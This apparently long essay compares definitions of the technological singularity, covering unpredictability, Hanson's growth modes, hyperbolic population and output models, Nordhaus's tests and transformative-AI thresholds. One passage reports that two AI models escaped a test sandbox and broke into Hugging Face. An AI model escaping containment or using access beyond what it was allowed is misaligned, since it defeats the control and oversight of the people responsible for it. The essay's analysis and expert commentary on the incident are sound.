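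Even if these forecasts are right, a schoolteacher could not learn from them whether she will have a job or whether her town will still exist. As Chislenko's account of prediction would suggest, Bostrom and Vinge may have been thinking of different quantities. Bostrom also thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability a defining feature of the singularity, because doing so creates a mental block. If people could know nothing about the world after a singularity, they could not know which present actions would make it go better, and they would have no reason to try. Hanson complained that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for trying to analyze that world, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if they arrived gradually.

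### Wars and market crashes

A stock-market crash surprises nearly everyone, and few people can say at the start of a major war what the world will look like at the end, yet people don't usually call either one a singularity. Sandberg's wording doesn't clearly exclude them, since it can be met by "rapid change" alone, which wars bring. Requiring the event to affect most of humanity wouldn't solve the problem, because the Second World War altered lives on every inhabited continent.

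One difference is that people can usually make sense of a crash afterwards. They did not know when it would happen, but they already knew what a crash was, and they can explain this one in terms of debt, panic and falling prices. The same is true of a recent event that some people have taken as a sign of the singularity. According to University of Sydney (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its AI models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the test environment "wasn't properly sandboxed", meaning that it wasn't properly isolated from other systems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that a person at OpenAI had launched the test and that a physical firewall would have prevented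 the break-in. He also denied that we have reached a point where we can no longer see into the future. The incident may have surprised OpenAI, but both men could explain it with ideas that engineers have had for decades.

The definition might instead require that people be unable to understand the change even after it has happened. This would exclude crashes and wars, and it fits Vinge's phrase about less understandable progress better than "unpredictable" does. But understanding also varies from person to person. Many people who lost their savings in 2008 still could not explain the securities that caused the trouble, so the crash might count as a singularity for them. To exclude it, the definition would have to require that even the best-informed people alive could not understand the change, given time to study it and someone willing to explain it. If Hanson is right about general concepts,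 nothing may ever meet that condition, and superintelligence could remake the Earth without causing a singularity under this definition.

The other way to exclude wars is to require that foresight fail because of minds greater than human. This works unless such a mind starts the war. But the definition then depends mainly on superhuman minds, and unpredictability becomes a possible consequence of them, which is how Bostrom wanted to treat it.

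## Definitions based on the growth of the whole world economy

Several writers define the singularity as a change in how fast the world economy grows, which economists can measure without settling any questions about minds or foresight. World output, or gross world product, is the value of everything people produce in a year, adjusted for inflation. An economy that grows 5 percent a year has a doubling time of about 14 years, and one that grows 100 percent a year doubles every year.

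These definitions require world economic growth to speed up, a condition that Chalmers and Thorstad leave out. A superintelligence that stayed in its own niche would meet both of their definitions but not these, because world output would grow just as before. Some writers require a jump from one steady growth rate to a much higher one. Others mean growth that keeps accelerating, so that mathematically, output or population becomes infinite at a particular date.

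### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes economic history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own doubling time. The figures here come from the May 2000 revision.

Nobody measured world output before the last century or two, so Hanson used estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so De Long could estimate their output from population estimates. Hanson replaced the oldest estimates with newer ones, based partly on genetic evidence, that put about ten thousand human ancestors on Earth two million years ago. His series has 54 figures, only two of them from before 10,000 BC. It measures output in multiples of one person's subsistence income, so for most of the period the figures are close to the size of the population.

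Hanson then fitted curves to the series. A sum of exponentials behaves like a sequence of modes, because a slow-growing term can be the largest at first until a faster one overtakes it. Four terms matched the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. But one term, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponded to no recognisable way of life and seemed only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. He therefore replaced the sum with (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes. When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch between modes more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. With this formula, three modes were enough to fit the data with an average error of 1.7 percent.

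| What grew | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

Hanson included brain size, which is not a measure of output, only for comparison. The last row doesn't match the recent doubling time of world output, about 15 years, because in the fitted model the industrial revolution was still going on in 2000. This follows from the fitted values of a, which were 2.4 for farming but only 0.094 for industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farming having competed with hunting for the same land and labour and so replaced it, whereas farming and industry helped each other grow. The change to industry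 may also look slow in world totals because countries industrialised at different times.

Hanson tested the models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting output growth over the next hundred years. The actual increase was 37-fold. The four-term sum forecast 35-fold, but the three-mode model, which he preferred, forecast only 22-fold because it placed the industrial mode's takeover around 2060. He concluded that the model predicts growth rates more reliably than dates.

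In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson used "singularity" for the switches between growth modes. He defined it as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by very rapid and uneven change. Very few developments meet this definition. Fire, writing, computers and plastics do not, because each arrived within a growth mode and did not change its basic growth rate. Worldwide adoption is therefore not enough to make an invention a singularity.

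Under this definition, a jump between growth modes has to show in the total economy, but most people need not take part when it begins. Suppose that a new economy starts at a thousandth of the size of the old one and doubles every month, while the old one keeps doubling every 15 years. After ten months the two are about equal. After twenty, the new economy is about a thousand times larger and the total doubles every month, although nobody in the old economy has done anything differently. Hanson describes the start of farming similarly. A few of the four million people then alive settled down, and their communities grew until they made up most of the world's population.

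### A week to a month

The 2008 article uses rounder figures than the table. Output doubled about every 900 years under farming, some 250 times as fast as under hunting. Under industry, it doubled about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as under farming. If the next speed-up fell in the same range, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

That does not follow from the numbers next to it. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. The article doesn't explain the difference, but Hanson probably used the six-year doubling time from his three-mode model. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson (2004) wrote that the world is still slowly approaching "a real industry doubling time of about six years". Six years divided by 60 is about five weeks, and divided by 250 is about nine days, close to what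 he published.

Even so, the six-year doubling time is inconsistent with the factor of 60, which Hanson got by comparing 900 years with 15. If the true industrial doubling time is six years, industry grew 150 times as fast as farming, and the range for the next mode narrows to between nine days and two weeks. The 2004 essay avoids this inconsistency by using speed-ups of 150 to 300 to get a range of seven to sixteen days.

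The choice of formula affects the forecast more than this slip does. From the same data, the four-term sum gave possible doubling times for the next mode of 0.05 (about eighteen days), 0.1, 1 or 4 years. A forecast based on two or three earlier jumps could not be precise. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

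Hanson also sketched how such a change might look from year to year if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution. The world economy would grow by 6 percent in 2040 and perhaps half a percentage point faster in 2041, no more than an ordinary fluctuation. Growth would then be 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044, 150 percent in 2045 and 500 percent in 2046.

He thought only a substitute for human labour could do this. About 70 percent of world income pays for labour, and the number of workers can't grow faster than people can raise children. Machine workers would remove that limit, and they would only have to match people in most mental tasks.

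When Hal Finney reposted the 2004 essay on a mailing list, he noted that it was in tension with another of Hanson's papers, which had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. Hanson's point about labour only partly resolves this tension, because it explains how growth could stay very fast once machines did most of the work, but not why firms would hand that work to machines within a few years.

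### Hall's rule

In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, the futurist J. Storrs Hall turns the idea of growth modes into an explicit test. He argues that a toaster that could translate the Bhagavad Gita into Korean while it warmed the bread would change nothing important. Smart people and machines matter, in his view, because they do what needs doing faster and more cheaply, which raises output. He therefore proposes to measure the singularity by the growth rate of the world economy, whether the extra intelligence is human or artificial. He isn't interested in "local improvements" that don't significantly affect the total.

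Hall's definition excludes local change more plainly than any other considered so far. A laboratory full of superhuman machines would not meet it until its products made the world economy grow noticeably faster. But he gives no number for "significantly", and his definition depends on the size of the effect, not its location, so one country's factories could meet it on their own.

Hall found Hanson's forecast hard to believe. He pointed out that a series of equal jumps in growth rate would still produce infinite growth in a finite time. If every growth mode lasted ten doublings and was a hundred times as fast as the one before, a mode lasting 150 years would be followed by one lasting 18 months, then one lasting five and a half days, and the economy would double infinitely often in less than 152 years. To avoid this, Hall let the jumps shrink by a factor of about four each time, from 250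 for farming to 60 for industry and then 15 for the next mode, which would shorten the doubling time from 15 years to one.

Hall called this estimate "a shot in the dark", but he had some other evidence for it. The number of scientific papers was doubling every 15 years in the 1700s, long before the world economy grew that fast. If fast growth in knowledge determines how fast the economy later grows, computing, which doubles in roughly a year, might have the same effect now. Hall expected economic growth to rise from about 5 percent a year to between 70 and 100 percent over roughly a decade, sometime in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s. Growth in his singularity would be far slower than in Hanson's, but still about fifteen times as fast as any the world economy has sustained.

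### Growth that becomes infinite at a date

A quantity can reach infinity by a fixed date only if its growth rate rises as it grows. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave a reason why this might happen.

Kremer made two assumptions. The first is that more people have more ideas, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The second is that people remain at subsistence income, because whenever technology raises output the population grows until the gain per head is gone. Let L be population and A the level of technology, and suppose for simplicity that the world can feed a number of people proportional to A. Then L and A grow at the same rate. The growth rate of A is c times L, where c is a constant, so the growth rate of L is also c times L. The growth rate of L is its yearly increase, L′, divided by L, which gives

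L′ = cL².

Dividing both sides by L² and integrating gives −1/L = ct plus a constant. If t* is the date at which 1/L reaches zero, the solution is

L = 1/(c(t* − t)).

Population goes to infinity at t*. Each doubling takes half the time that remains. With a hundred years left, the first doubling takes fifty years, the next twenty-five, and so on. In Sandberg's account of Kremer's full model, the population the world can feed is proportional to a power of A rather than to A itself. This changes the constant c but not the form of the equation.

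The model treats humanity as a single pool, so an idea from anywhere raises output everywhere. This assumption is convenient for modeling two thousand years of history, but because the equations contain only totals, they cannot describe a person or a region left out.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois had found the same curve in population figures more than thirty years before. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that creatures able to communicate might do the opposite. They can form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition may be a more effective one. The engineers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula

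N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula missed the estimates by about 7 percent on average. At 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026, the number becomes infinite, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years. They joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve to death but "be squeezed to death".

The formula predicted world population well for several decades. In 1987, Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the formula's curve in 1994. It fell below the curve around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*, which plots newer data against the formula.

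The gap then widened quickly. The formula gives a world population of seven billion in the middle of 2000 and eight billion in late 2003. National Geographic's *Earth now has 8 billion people* cites United Nations estimates that the population actually reached eight billion around November 2022, a dozen years after it reached seven billion. The formula gives about 45 billion for that month.

*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the formula's neglect of finite resources. The breakdown of Kremer's second assumption seems a better explanation. Population growth slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer and better educated, not because food ran out. Better technology then raised incomes instead of population, which broke the feedback loop. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted a "peoplo-stat" to hold the average family at just above two children, and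 birth rates have since fallen most of the way to that level without one.

Sandberg reads such curves as a sign that a change of regime is coming. In this he follows the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who likened the change to a phase transition, such as water boiling. On this reading the 1960 paper was half right, because population growth did change its regime within a few decades of the date. But the change was a slowdown, and few people would call falling birth rates a technological singularity. A curve that heads for infinity may be a good warning that the trend can't continue, but it doesn't show what will change or in which direction.

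### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to output instead of population, fitting world output since 10,000 BC with a model in which the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, output reaches infinity in finite time. Kremer's equation is the case B = 1. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so whenever the economy doubled, its growth rate rose by a little under half.

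His main improvement on earlier work was to add chance. In his model an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, so the result is a range of possible histories instead of a single curve. He thought this might allow growth to stay finite, but the probability that no explosion would ever come was only about one in 10⁶⁹. The median date of the explosion was 2047.

Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite, which he noted would violate the laws of physics. One interpretation he offered is that growth will rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, and then meet a limit. Another is that the economy will destroy something it depends on and collapse. In either case, he thought, the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest. In reply to the usual objection that economists are used to steady growth, he noted that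 their standard models produce it only if they assume that some input grows at a fixed rate.

The date at which the curve reaches infinity depends on the data used. Hanson had also tried a curve of this kind, which reached infinity in 2004. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth between AD 0 and 500 points to a date between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 to about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 to the later twentieth century. These dates are close together compared with ten thousand years of history, but several have already passed.

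Hanson and Roodman disagree about what a singularity would be. Hanson describes the arrival of farming and industry as sudden changes in the growth rate, with steady growth between them. On Roodman's graph, these changes "shrink to gentle undulations" along one accelerating line. If Roodman is right, no earlier period ended in a singularity, because growth was speeding up the whole time.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel tested the claim, which he traced to Kremer, that from the start of farming until the twentieth century the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. He objected that the figures for early periods are too unreliable to distinguish this pattern from a few distinct jumps in growth. De Long, for example, derived output for the ancient world from historians' population estimates, which were for widely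 spaced dates and often based on informed guesswork. If the figures for 5000 BC and 4000 BC both carry large errors, nobody can tell whether growth rose steadily between those dates or jumped midway.

A reply posted under Garfinkel's essay, apparently by Roodman, made two points. First, growth "in proportion" to size means a B of exactly 1, but any B above zero gives acceleration, so evidence against the strict version does not rule out the looser one. Second, almost nobody in the debate, including Hanson, had used an explicit statistical model to measure how well the rival curves fit. The second point weakens one of Hanson's better arguments. His sum of exponentials missed the data by 1.8 percent and his accelerating curve by 10 percent, but the sum has more adjustable numbers, and a curve with more of them can usually fit better.

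Other evidence is mixed. The physicist Victor Yakovenko, in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, revisited von Foerster's pattern with population data up to 2023. He found that population first grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 1,400 years, and that growth then gradually began to accelerate and sped up again around 1700. This partly supports both sides. *Phase transitions and AGI* points out that if a larger population were the main cause of growth, the industrial revolution should have begun in France or Spain, not in Britain and the Netherlands. And Hanson himself, in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, expected the passage from foraging to farming to have been a smooth acceleration between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, a period so long that a jump would be hard to distinguish from gradual change.

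Some economists doubt that even modern growth is exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages, and *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that professional forecasts also fit this pattern. If so, the growth rate of productivity should gradually fall, just as a raise of a thousand dollars every year is a smaller percentage of a worker's pay each time. But Philippon also found that the yearly increases became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so his result still allows for jumps in growth, though more frequent and much smaller ones than Hanson's.

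Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that it matters little for the future whether past growth accelerated smoothly or in Hanson's distinct modes. He thinks the data fit smooth acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously, and notes that Hanson's modes also imply a dramatic speed-up this century. He may be right about the forecast, but the dispute still matters for the definition, because smooth acceleration has no particular moment when one growth rate gives way to another.

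A comment on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* suggests a third possibility, that the fastest growth in history is already over. World output grew about 6 percent a year around 1965, but about 3.5 percent a year three doublings later. The commenter could find no earlier case in which the economy was growing more slowly after doubling three times.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs of a singularity in American data. He defined it as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, a rate at which the economy doubles in just under four years.

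His argument depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, then as computing gets cheaper, firms shift so much work to it that its share of their costs rises. If it is below one, firms soon have all the computing they can use, and scarce inputs such as labour make up most of their costs. Economic growth is then limited by the slowest-growing essential input, however fast computers improve.

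Nordhaus simulated an economy in which capital easily replaces labor, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. He held the workforce constant and let technology improve capital by 10 percent a year. Growth changed little for decades, then soared after about 70 years. In this model the growth rate rises without limit, though output never becomes infinite at a particular date. Wages were also rising by 200 percent a year in year 80, although workers' share of income had fallen almost to nothing.

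The simulation gave him a list of things to look for in real statistics. He judged the results as follows.

| If a singularity were coming | What the American data showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capital would replace labour easily (elasticity above one) | An elasticity close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth would accelerate | A peak in the 1950s, and 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
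| Capital's share of income would rise | A rise of almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital would grow ever faster relative to output | A slow fall in the overall ratio since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital would become a larger share of all capital | A rising share, mainly from software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Gains that statisticians miss in computing would raise productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

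Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fall fastest. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, they shifted slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by about a tenth of a percentage point a year.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Even the two positive results implied a distant date. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years, and information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent of the capital stock.

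These extrapolations deserve little trust, and Nordhaus called the one for capital's share primitive. In his simulation, growth accelerates late and very suddenly, so a straight line drawn through the decades before it would miss the acceleration. The negative results are stronger evidence, but only about the period they cover, and the economic data end in 2015, before today's AI systems existed. According to Futurism, an earlier draft had seven indicators, two of which pointed towards a singularity. Nordhaus (2021) later published the study in an economics journal. In a report on AI and growth, Open Philanthropy likewise found no sign that growth in output per head was speeding up in the leading economies. It had been about 2 percent a year since 1900 and, if anything, had recently slowed.

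Nordhaus also leaves open whether his definition applies to a single country or the whole world. He writes of "the economic growth rate" and uses data from the United States to test for a singularity. A small country that discovers oil can grow by more than 20 percent for a year or two, but nobody calls that a singularity. His threshold makes sense only if the growth lasts and occurs in the world economy, or at least in an economy large enough to affect the world total.

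### Four years and one year

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a precise threshold for a slow takeoff that avoids this ambiguity. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles within a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast.

Christiano's two doublings make a convenient scale for the singularity, although he was not defining it. Anyone with figures for world output can apply them without deciding whether a machine is intelligent or who can no longer foresee what comes next. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, which is close to Nordhaus's 20 percent. The faster doubling matches Hall's forecast. Open Philanthropy's report defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, a threshold between the two.

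Hanson's imagined path for the 2040s shows that a small difference in growth can change the test's result. With growth of 6.5, 8, 14 and 50 percent in the years from 2041 to 2044, output would grow to 1.97 times its initial size. It would then grow by 150 percent in 2045. Counted in calendar years, the takeoff is fast because the economy narrowly fails to double in four years before it more than doubles in one.

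The test works poorly as a warning. Statisticians can confirm a four-year doubling only after the four years are over. Because the test measures only world output, it would not detect a system that outperformed every human scientist until that system's work had raised production.

### What output can miss

Hanson chose world output because it measures how far technology and capital help people "get things they value", but it does not measure this very well for most of his series. Before industry, output was nearly proportional to population, and farming made growth 250 times as fast by feeding more people at about the same low standard of living. A farmer's descendant three thousand years later would have lived little better, despite the growth that Hanson's curve records.

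The economy Hanson expects next has the same feature. In the 2008 article, most workers are computer copies of human brains. Because copying is cheap, their number grows even faster than output, and their wages fall until they barely cover electricity and the rent on a few cubic centimetres of space. People who own land or machine businesses become very rich, while people who depend on wages may not earn enough to live on. World output would double every few weeks whether most of the economy's inhabitants were flourishing or miserable.

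Some people also doubt that the growth rate would still mean anything. When the economist Arnold Kling discussed Hanson's article on Econlib (2008), a reader asked what it could mean for the world economy to double in a month, and who would be spending all that money. Kling answered that the economy would produce twice as much real stuff each month, and that the growth of the last fifty years would have looked just as ridiculous in 1500. That answers the question about spending, but a comment on Overcoming Bias raises a harder problem, which is that output is "not a thing". It is a weighted sum of very different goods, and statisticians might have to calculate it in a new way after a jump. If most goods in the new economy did not exist in the old one, and machines bought most of them, old prices would be a poor guide to how much output had grown.

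Output figures can also understate a change, because they weight growth in each kind of good by how much people spend on it. Something that becomes both excellent and nearly free therefore adds little. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, complained that the statistics already miss much of what Silicon Valley makes. Nordhaus accepted that official figures understate growth in several industries, including mobile phones, but he did not find the unmeasured boom that Varian suspected. A cure for ageing that cost a dollar a dose might change every human life and, for the first few years, add less to world output than a good year for car sales. Hall used output because intelligence matters when it gets useful things done. The cure would do something useful for everybody, but his test might still class it as a change that doesn't significantly affect total output.

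## What makes a change a transition rather than a disruption

A cheap cure for ageing would alter every human life but barely affect measured economic output, so the growth rate cannot be the only measure of how large a change is. Several writers instead consider the kind of change, asking whether one lasting way of organising life has replaced another.

A disruption breaks a group's existing way of living or working, usually faster than its members can adjust. It has to affect them deeply, but the group can be small and the damage can be temporary. A transition is a deep and permanent change from one form of organisation, or one rate of growth, to another. It may take centuries, and it is less clear how widespread it has to be.

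Streaming put most video-rental shops out of business within about ten years. The owners and staff lost their livelihoods, and the shops are not coming back. But this was a disruption rather than a transition, because the shops' former customers still watch films at home, and neither the economy nor family life works differently as a result. A disruption that affects many more people is not necessarily a transition either. In the spring of 2020, most countries closed their schools, which upset the lives of more than a billion children, but the schools later reopened with much the same classrooms and timetables.

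Someone who studies the film business could still call streaming a transition, because within that business one lasting arrangement replaced another. Whether a change is a transition therefore depends on which system we have in mind. In arguments about the singularity, the system is usually society or the economy as a whole.

"Singularity" is harder to classify because its definitions have different requirements. Hanson's requires a lasting jump in the growth of the whole economy, so every singularity in his sense is also a transition. Chalmers's doesn't require society to change, so a superintelligence that kept to its own niche would meet it without disrupting anyone. Speed isn't a settled requirement either, since Eden, in *The Technological Singularity*, allows the turning point to last from a few hours to several decades.

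### A new level of organisation

The phase transition in Sandberg's list comes closest to making a singularity a kind of transition. In physics, a phase transition is a change of state, as when water freezes and the same molecules form a crystal. The cooling may be steady, but the water freezes at one particular temperature. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who called the industrial revolution a phase transition after which "the system's dynamics have been unalterably changed". Mokyr added the permanence, since ice can melt again. Freezing can also be partial, as when a lake stays liquid all winter under a layer of ice.

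Valentin Turchin, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described more exactly how a new level of organisation appears. In what he called a metasystem transition, several systems become integrated "so that a new level of control emerges". In his account, as described in Principia Cybernetica's *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, the original system first multiplies, and then something establishes control over the copies. The copies often specialise, as the cells of a body do, but Turchin did not require this. Turchin and Joslyn (1993) trace a series of these transitions in animals. A simple reflex is the control of movement, and a complex reflex is the control of simple reflexes. The series continues through learned association and human thinking to culture, which they define as the control of human thinking.

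Taken literally, the two steps are easy to satisfy. A baker who opens four more shops and appoints an area manager has multiplied a system and added control over the copies. Turchin allowed for metasystem transitions "of various scales" and counted only the large ones, such as the formation of multicellular organisms and of human society, as major events in evolution. His definition specifies a kind of change but no minimum size. Sandberg also complained that the transition is undefined without a detailed model of the parts being joined.

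Under Turchin's definition, a transition need not include all of humanity, so a superorganism made of one city's inhabitants would qualify. Some who use the idea forecast a particular transition that would reach everyone. Sandberg reports that Francis Heylighen, another cyberneticist, expects a global superorganism to form fairly soon, because people coordinate over ever larger distances and solutions found in one place spread ever faster to others.

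### What biologists count as a major transition

The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out a similar idea in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. They focused on a few events in which living things that had reproduced separately became parts of something larger, as when genes joined into genomes and cells into bodies.

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, reduce the idea of a major transition to two conditions. The first is mutual dependence, which means that things that could once reproduce on their own can now do so only as part of the larger unit. The second is that conflict within the unit is negligible, so biologists can treat it as a single organism. An animal's cells meet both conditions. The cells of some slime moulds gather into a stalked body when their environment is harsh, but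 they meet neither condition, because they can live apart for many generations and some of them cheat by benefiting from the group without contributing.

Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, uses a looser set of features: independent units join, they usually divide labour, and a new way of storing and passing on information appears. He adds that nobody ever claimed every transition would have every feature. His revised list of transitions runs from the first primitive cells to societies with language.

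None of these criteria requires a minimum share of living things to take part. Multicellular life arose more than twenty times, but it became spectacular only in plants, animals and fungi, and most organisms stayed single-celled. Szathmáry accepts that the Earth can still be seen as dominated by prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus). He sees no problem in this because his theory concerns the growing complexity of certain lineages, not that of whole ecosystems.

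But the two accounts classify an amoeba called *Paulinella* differently, because only Szathmáry's considers what a transition led to. Some *Paulinella* species can photosynthesise because an ancestor took in a bacterium that became part of the cell, as the ancestors of plants had done more than a billion years ago. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), while there are more than 500,000 species of land plants. West and colleagues include *Paulinella* among the major transitions because what happened to its cells meets their two conditions. Szathmáry classes it as a "limited transition", meaning one that has the usual features but did not lead to a great spread of new forms.

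This gives good support to the view that a transition need not include most of life, and some support to the view that a *major* one needs large consequences. Suppose a thousand people merged so completely with one another and their machines that none could survive or have children outside the group, and that they rarely came into conflict. They would meet both of West and colleagues' conditions while eight billion people carried on as before. In Szathmáry's terms, the merger would be a limited transition unless their descendants later multiplied and diversified.

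### Whether the comparison carries over to societies

Biologists disagree about whether human society has been through a major transition. West and colleagues list humans as meeting neither condition. Szathmáry includes societies with language, but he grants that human groups form and dissolve too easily to count in a purely biological sense. He relies on culture instead, because unrelated people cooperate on a large scale and groups pass on customs that help determine whether they flourish or decline. According to the philosopher Samir Okasha, one of the conceptual questions this research raises is what exactly an evolutionary transition is.

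Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, introduce a debate about whether society could come to dominate people as an organism dominates its cells. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how living things store and transmit information from changes that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. If this distinction is right, AI could change how people keep and pass on knowledge worldwide without making them parts of a superorganism, which would be a deeper change.

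Those outside a transition may also fare worse in a society than in nature, though even in nature a transition can affect them. Early photosynthetic bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, and *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model* points out that every organism alive today has inherited that atmosphere, whether or not it descends from them. The same paper discusses two ways an early success could prevent later ones. The first lineage to evolve an innovation may occupy the available living space, so that latecomers cannot compete. Or it may "pull up the ladder" by destroying the conditions in which it began, as oxygen may have destroyed the chemistry from which life arose. Either could explain why some innovations seem to have happened only once, but nobody has shown that either does.

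A transition that only one group of people undergoes can be a disruption for those who had no part in it. Different groups of people usually need the same land, water and customers, so the group that changes can push the others out. Bacteria seldom need what animals need, and many do very well inside them. Their survival is good evidence that a transition can be partial, but it should not reassure people who expect to be left out of one, since they would probably be competing for the same resources.

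### Thresholds that writers proposed instead

Some writers have avoided or narrowed the word "singularity" and defined a threshold by its effects on society. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced Open Philanthropy's term "transformative AI" for systems that might have an enormous effect even if they lacked many human abilities. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that "transformative" had come to cover too many different things, and divided it into three levels. Chace (2015), in *Two Singularities*, kept the word "singularity" but applied it to work, arguing that an "economic singularity" would probably arrive well before the technological one. ADP's *Preparing for Economic Singularity* (2018) quotes the definition from Chace's book *Surviving AI*.

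| Threshold | Wording | What share it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, rough definition (Karnofsky) | AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution" | No figure |
| Transformative AI, one of three detailed versions (Karnofsky) | AI able to do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks behind "the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, and/or over 50%" of all wages | More than half of jobs or wages, as they stood in 2016 |
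| Narrowly transformative AI (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Potential for "practically irreversible change focused primarily in a specific domain or sector of society" | One domain, such as warfare or education |
| Transformative AI (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Potential for practically irreversible change "broad enough to impact most important aspects of life and society" | Most important aspects of life, but no stated share of people |
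| Radically transformative AI (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | As above, with "radical changes to the metrics used to measure human progress and well-being", or the reversal of seemingly irreversible trends | As above, with no figure for "radical" |
| Economic singularity (Chace) | AI "renders most of us unemployed, and indeed unemployable, because our jobs have been automated" | More than half of people |

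Under Karnofsky's rough definition, even AI with narrow abilities counts if its effect is vast enough. He imagined AI that was good at only a few things, such as generating scientific hypotheses and designing experiments, but that sped up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. In one of his other two detailed versions, AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then becomes the main driver of a transition on that scale. In the other, the driver is itself an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

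The version about jobs depends only on what AI can do, so the condition would be met as soon as suitable systems existed, even if every firm kept its staff and nobody's working life had changed. Because of the "and/or", AI could also meet the condition without being able to do most workers' jobs. Pay is much higher in rich countries, so the mostly well-paid jobs that AI could do might account for half of world wages. Karnofsky thought anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other.

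In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser found that most people who came across the rough definition of transformative AI thought it meant a much smaller change than intended. To show the scale, he plotted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. AI could therefore match the arrival of electricity or computers and still not meet the definition.

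Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of change, with electricity at a level of its own. Change at every level must be practically irreversible, meaning that it "cannot be reversed given the will, knowledge, and resources of any motivated group". They also follow an earlier definition, under which irreversible change is long-lasting, extremely costly or impossible to undo, and creates, destroys or impairs something with no functional equivalent. The end of video shops doesn't meet the last condition, because streaming does nearly the same job.

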